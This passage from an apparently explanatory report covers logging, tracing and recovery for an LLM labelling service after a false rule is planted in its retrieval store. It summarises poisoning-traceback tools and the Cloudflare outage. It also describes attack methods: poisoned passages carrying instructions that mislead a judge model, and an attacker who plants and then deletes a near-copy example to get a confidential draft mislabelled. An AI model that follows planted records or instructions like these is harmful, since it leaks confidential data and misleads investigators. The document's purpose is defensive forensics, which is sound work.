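If the query contains the full text of a draft, the log also stores Confidential documents. Anyone who can read the log can read the earnings figures, even if every label is correct. Errico and colleagues add that attackers have a reason to target logs and monitoring screens, because altering them can hide an attack.

Existing designs differ in how much text they log. KYA records full prompts, responses and tool calls so that investigators can see what an agent did. The format in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* records hashes that point to text stored elsewhere. Errico and colleagues recommend replacing personal data and passwords with a redacted version and a note of what the log left out. But redaction prevents an exact replay, because the model might have reacted to the missing words.

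For a labelling service, the best compromise is probably to log the document's identifier and hash and leave its text in the document store, which already restricts access. The document store then has to keep the version that was logged. If the log needs sensitive text, the company should encrypt it and limit who can read it, as *AuthGuard-R* also advises. Even a hash can reveal a short text, because anyone who sees it can hash likely guesses and compare the results.

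A company may also have to erase old text without breaking the chain. In the design *aiAuthZ* describes, each entry's hash covers a digest of the sensitive text, not the encrypted text. After the retention period, the system clears the encrypted text, keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new entry recording the erasure, so the chain still passes its check. The invented company could keep texts for a few months and hashes for several years. If it deleted the hashes after 30 days, it could not trace the effects of a false rule discovered after 60 days.

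### Tracing a wrong label to the record behind it

A log shows which eight pieces of guidance were in the prompt, but not which of them caused the wrong label. If the host logged hashes, the company should first compare them with the signed list, because a record that nobody approved is the most likely cause. If every record was approved, someone has to work out which one is false.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, a tool for a similar problem in question answering. Given a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, it retrieves the five most relevant passages and asks a language model whether each one is meant to produce that answer. It sets aside the passages that are and retrieves replacements until it has five that the model considers harmless. Across three attacks and three collections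 of questions, it classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly.

RAGForensics can also help separate attacks from ordinary mistakes. The operator removes the suspect passages and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the model itself probably caused it.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) later tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a model refuse to answer. On two collections of questions, RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned passages, because instructions in those passages misled the model judging them.

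Their own tool, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion. It scores each passage on how closely its embedding matches the question, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how much it increases the probability of the wrong answer. It then averages the scores and splits the passages into two clusters. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless passages and missed at most about 1% of poisoned ones. Removing the flagged passages cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004.

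*TracLLM* and *AttnTrace*, both from 2025, address the more general problem of finding which parts of a long input led to an output. *TracLLM* explains that, in practice, tracing starts with a wrong answer that users report, a checking system flags or developers find in testing. *AttnTrace* treats tracing as a way to find the source of an attack after defences have failed.

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a tool that looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It needs a log of the retrieved passages, the full prompt and the answer. It hides one passage at a time and runs the model again to see which removal weakens the wrong answer most. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside that passage. To limit computation, each round tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve phrases.

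Cui and Liu used an F1 score to measure how well the selected characters matched the false text. Averaged over six models, RAGCharacter scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on Natural Questions and between 0.69 and 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. The versions of RAGForensics and RAGOrigin that they adapted for this task scored between 0.36 and 0.82 on Natural Questions, averaged over four models. Locating false text this closely would be useful when a single added clause causes all the harm in a false rule.

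None of these tools has a published test on classification, and part of their method would work badly there. RAGCharacter saves time by first looking for passages that contain the wrong answer. This helps in question answering, where few passages contain a particular false name or date. In a labelling prompt, the wrong answer might be "Internal", which appears in every example with that label, whether or not the label is correct. RAGForensics would have the same problem, since any example labelled "Internal" encourages that answer.

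Hiding records and running the model again should transfer better. For one earnings draft, the host could remove each of the eight records in turn, as RAGuard does, which takes eight model calls. Several planted copies could defeat that test, but with five examples the host can try all 32 combinations of keeping and removing them while the rules stay fixed. This is practical for one document, but 120,000 documents would take 3.84 million calls. Both tests also depend on an accurate log. Cui and Liu exclude tampering with the infrastructure, so their results don't cover a server that misreports what it sent.

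### Recovering from six days of a false rule

Suppose the false Rule 12 was in use for six days before the reviewer found the four drafts, and the service labelled 120,000 documents in that time. The false rule was in the prompt for about 1,200 of them, if the search returned it only for the documents it concerned.

1. **Stop the harm.** The company publishes a new snapshot with the true Rule 12. It keeps the other changes from those six days, since most of them were probably legitimate.
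2. **Find the affected documents.** An investigator searches the log for the false rule's hash and gets a list of 1,200. The earliest entry also shows when the false rule first reached a prompt.
3. **Restrict access.** The file-sharing system treats all 1,200 as Confidential until someone has checked them.
4. **Run them again.** The host classifies the 1,200 on the last good snapshot, with the same model and prompt template.
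5. **Review the results.** A person checks any document that the model doesn't mark Confidential before the system reopens it.

Without record hashes, all 120,000 documents are suspect. Snapshot numbers alone wouldn't narrow the list, because every snapshot used in those six days contained the false rule. At the service's usual rate of one document every 4.3 seconds, reclassifying 1,200 documents takes less than an hour and a half, while reclassifying all 120,000 takes another six days.

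A full re-run would also make it hard to tell which labels the false rule had changed. Thornton and colleagues found that some labels change between identical runs. If just 1% did so here, 1,200 labels would change even without the false rule, as many as the rule could have affected.

The search by hash can miss affected documents, because the new wording may have changed which documents retrieved the rule. An earnings draft that should have received Rule 12 might have received another rule instead. The host can find these drafts by rerunning only the retrieval step for all 120,000 documents on the good snapshot, which takes no calls to the language model. It then adds to the hash search results any document that should have received Rule 12 but didn't.

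Running a document again restores only the system's normal accuracy. If the model is right 86% of the time, about 168 of the 1,200 documents will still get a wrong label under the true rule, so a person should check them before any become more widely available.

The investigator should also check the editor's and approver's other changes. If someone stole the editor's login, they may have altered other rules besides Rule 12.

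### Restoring a faulty data file at Cloudflare

An accident at Cloudflare, which carries and filters a large amount of web traffic, shows what this kind of recovery involves, although no language model or attacker played a part. Cloudflare (2025) explains that it uses a machine-learning model to score every request by whether it seems to come from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should consider, and a database query produces a new version of the file every five minutes.

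After engineers changed the database's permissions on 18 November 2025, the query returned duplicate rows, which more than doubled the total. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software allowed up to 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit and spread across the network.

The newer version of the software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers using it to block bots also blocked many real visitors. The older version's failure is closer to false guidance because the classifier kept returning answers that were wrong.

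| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the file is the cause and work on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | They stop producing new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in use worldwide and most traffic flows normally |
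| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Staff took more than two hours to find the cause, but six minutes to restore the old file worldwide once it had passed its test. For a while, only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and faulty files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. This, together with an unrelated failure of the company's status page, led staff to suspect an attack. A guidance service with several servers could also fail intermittently if only one of them had a false rule. Logging each server's identity would help reveal the pattern.

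The engineers also had to stop the program that made the files, or it would have replaced the good file with another faulty one. The invented company likewise has to stop any program that writes rules or saves examples automatically.

Cloudflare says it will check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks files from users, and add more switches for turning features off quickly. A guidance host should likewise keep its last good snapshot when a new one fails a check. A slower, staged release might have limited the outage, but Cloudflare releases these files quickly because bots change tactics fast.

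### What a rollback can't undo

Correcting a label changes who can open a document from then on, but it doesn't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded or forwarded. The company can check the file-sharing system's records to see who opened the 1,200 drafts while they were labeled Internal, then work out whom to contact and whether it has to report a leak. In content moderation, restoring a post after a week may be too late for the event it announced. A customs office can collect unpaid duty later, but it may not be able to recall goods that have left the country.

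Wrong labels also spread to other systems. If the company saved any of those six days' decisions as past examples, those examples will keep influencing new decisions after Rule 12 is corrected. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends recording who wrote each item in an AI agent's memory, which sources it came from and whether anyone verified it. If the company recorded the same details for its past examples, it could find and remove every example that came from a decision under the false rule. It would also have to retrain any classifier that had learned from those labels.

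Alparslan pointed out that a planted example is harder to investigate if the attacker deletes it after use. Suppose someone adds a near copy of an earnings draft, labels the copy Internal, waits for the real draft to receive the same label, and then removes the copy. The version history contains both changes if they used the publishing program, but neither if they wrote directly to the database or a compromised server generated a fake record.

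The host's log then has the only trace, and a hash alone doesn't show what the record contained. So the host should save a copy of each record the first time its hash appears. At an average of five kilobytes each, 30,000 examples would take 150 megabytes. The copies need the same protection as the library, because some are Confidential.
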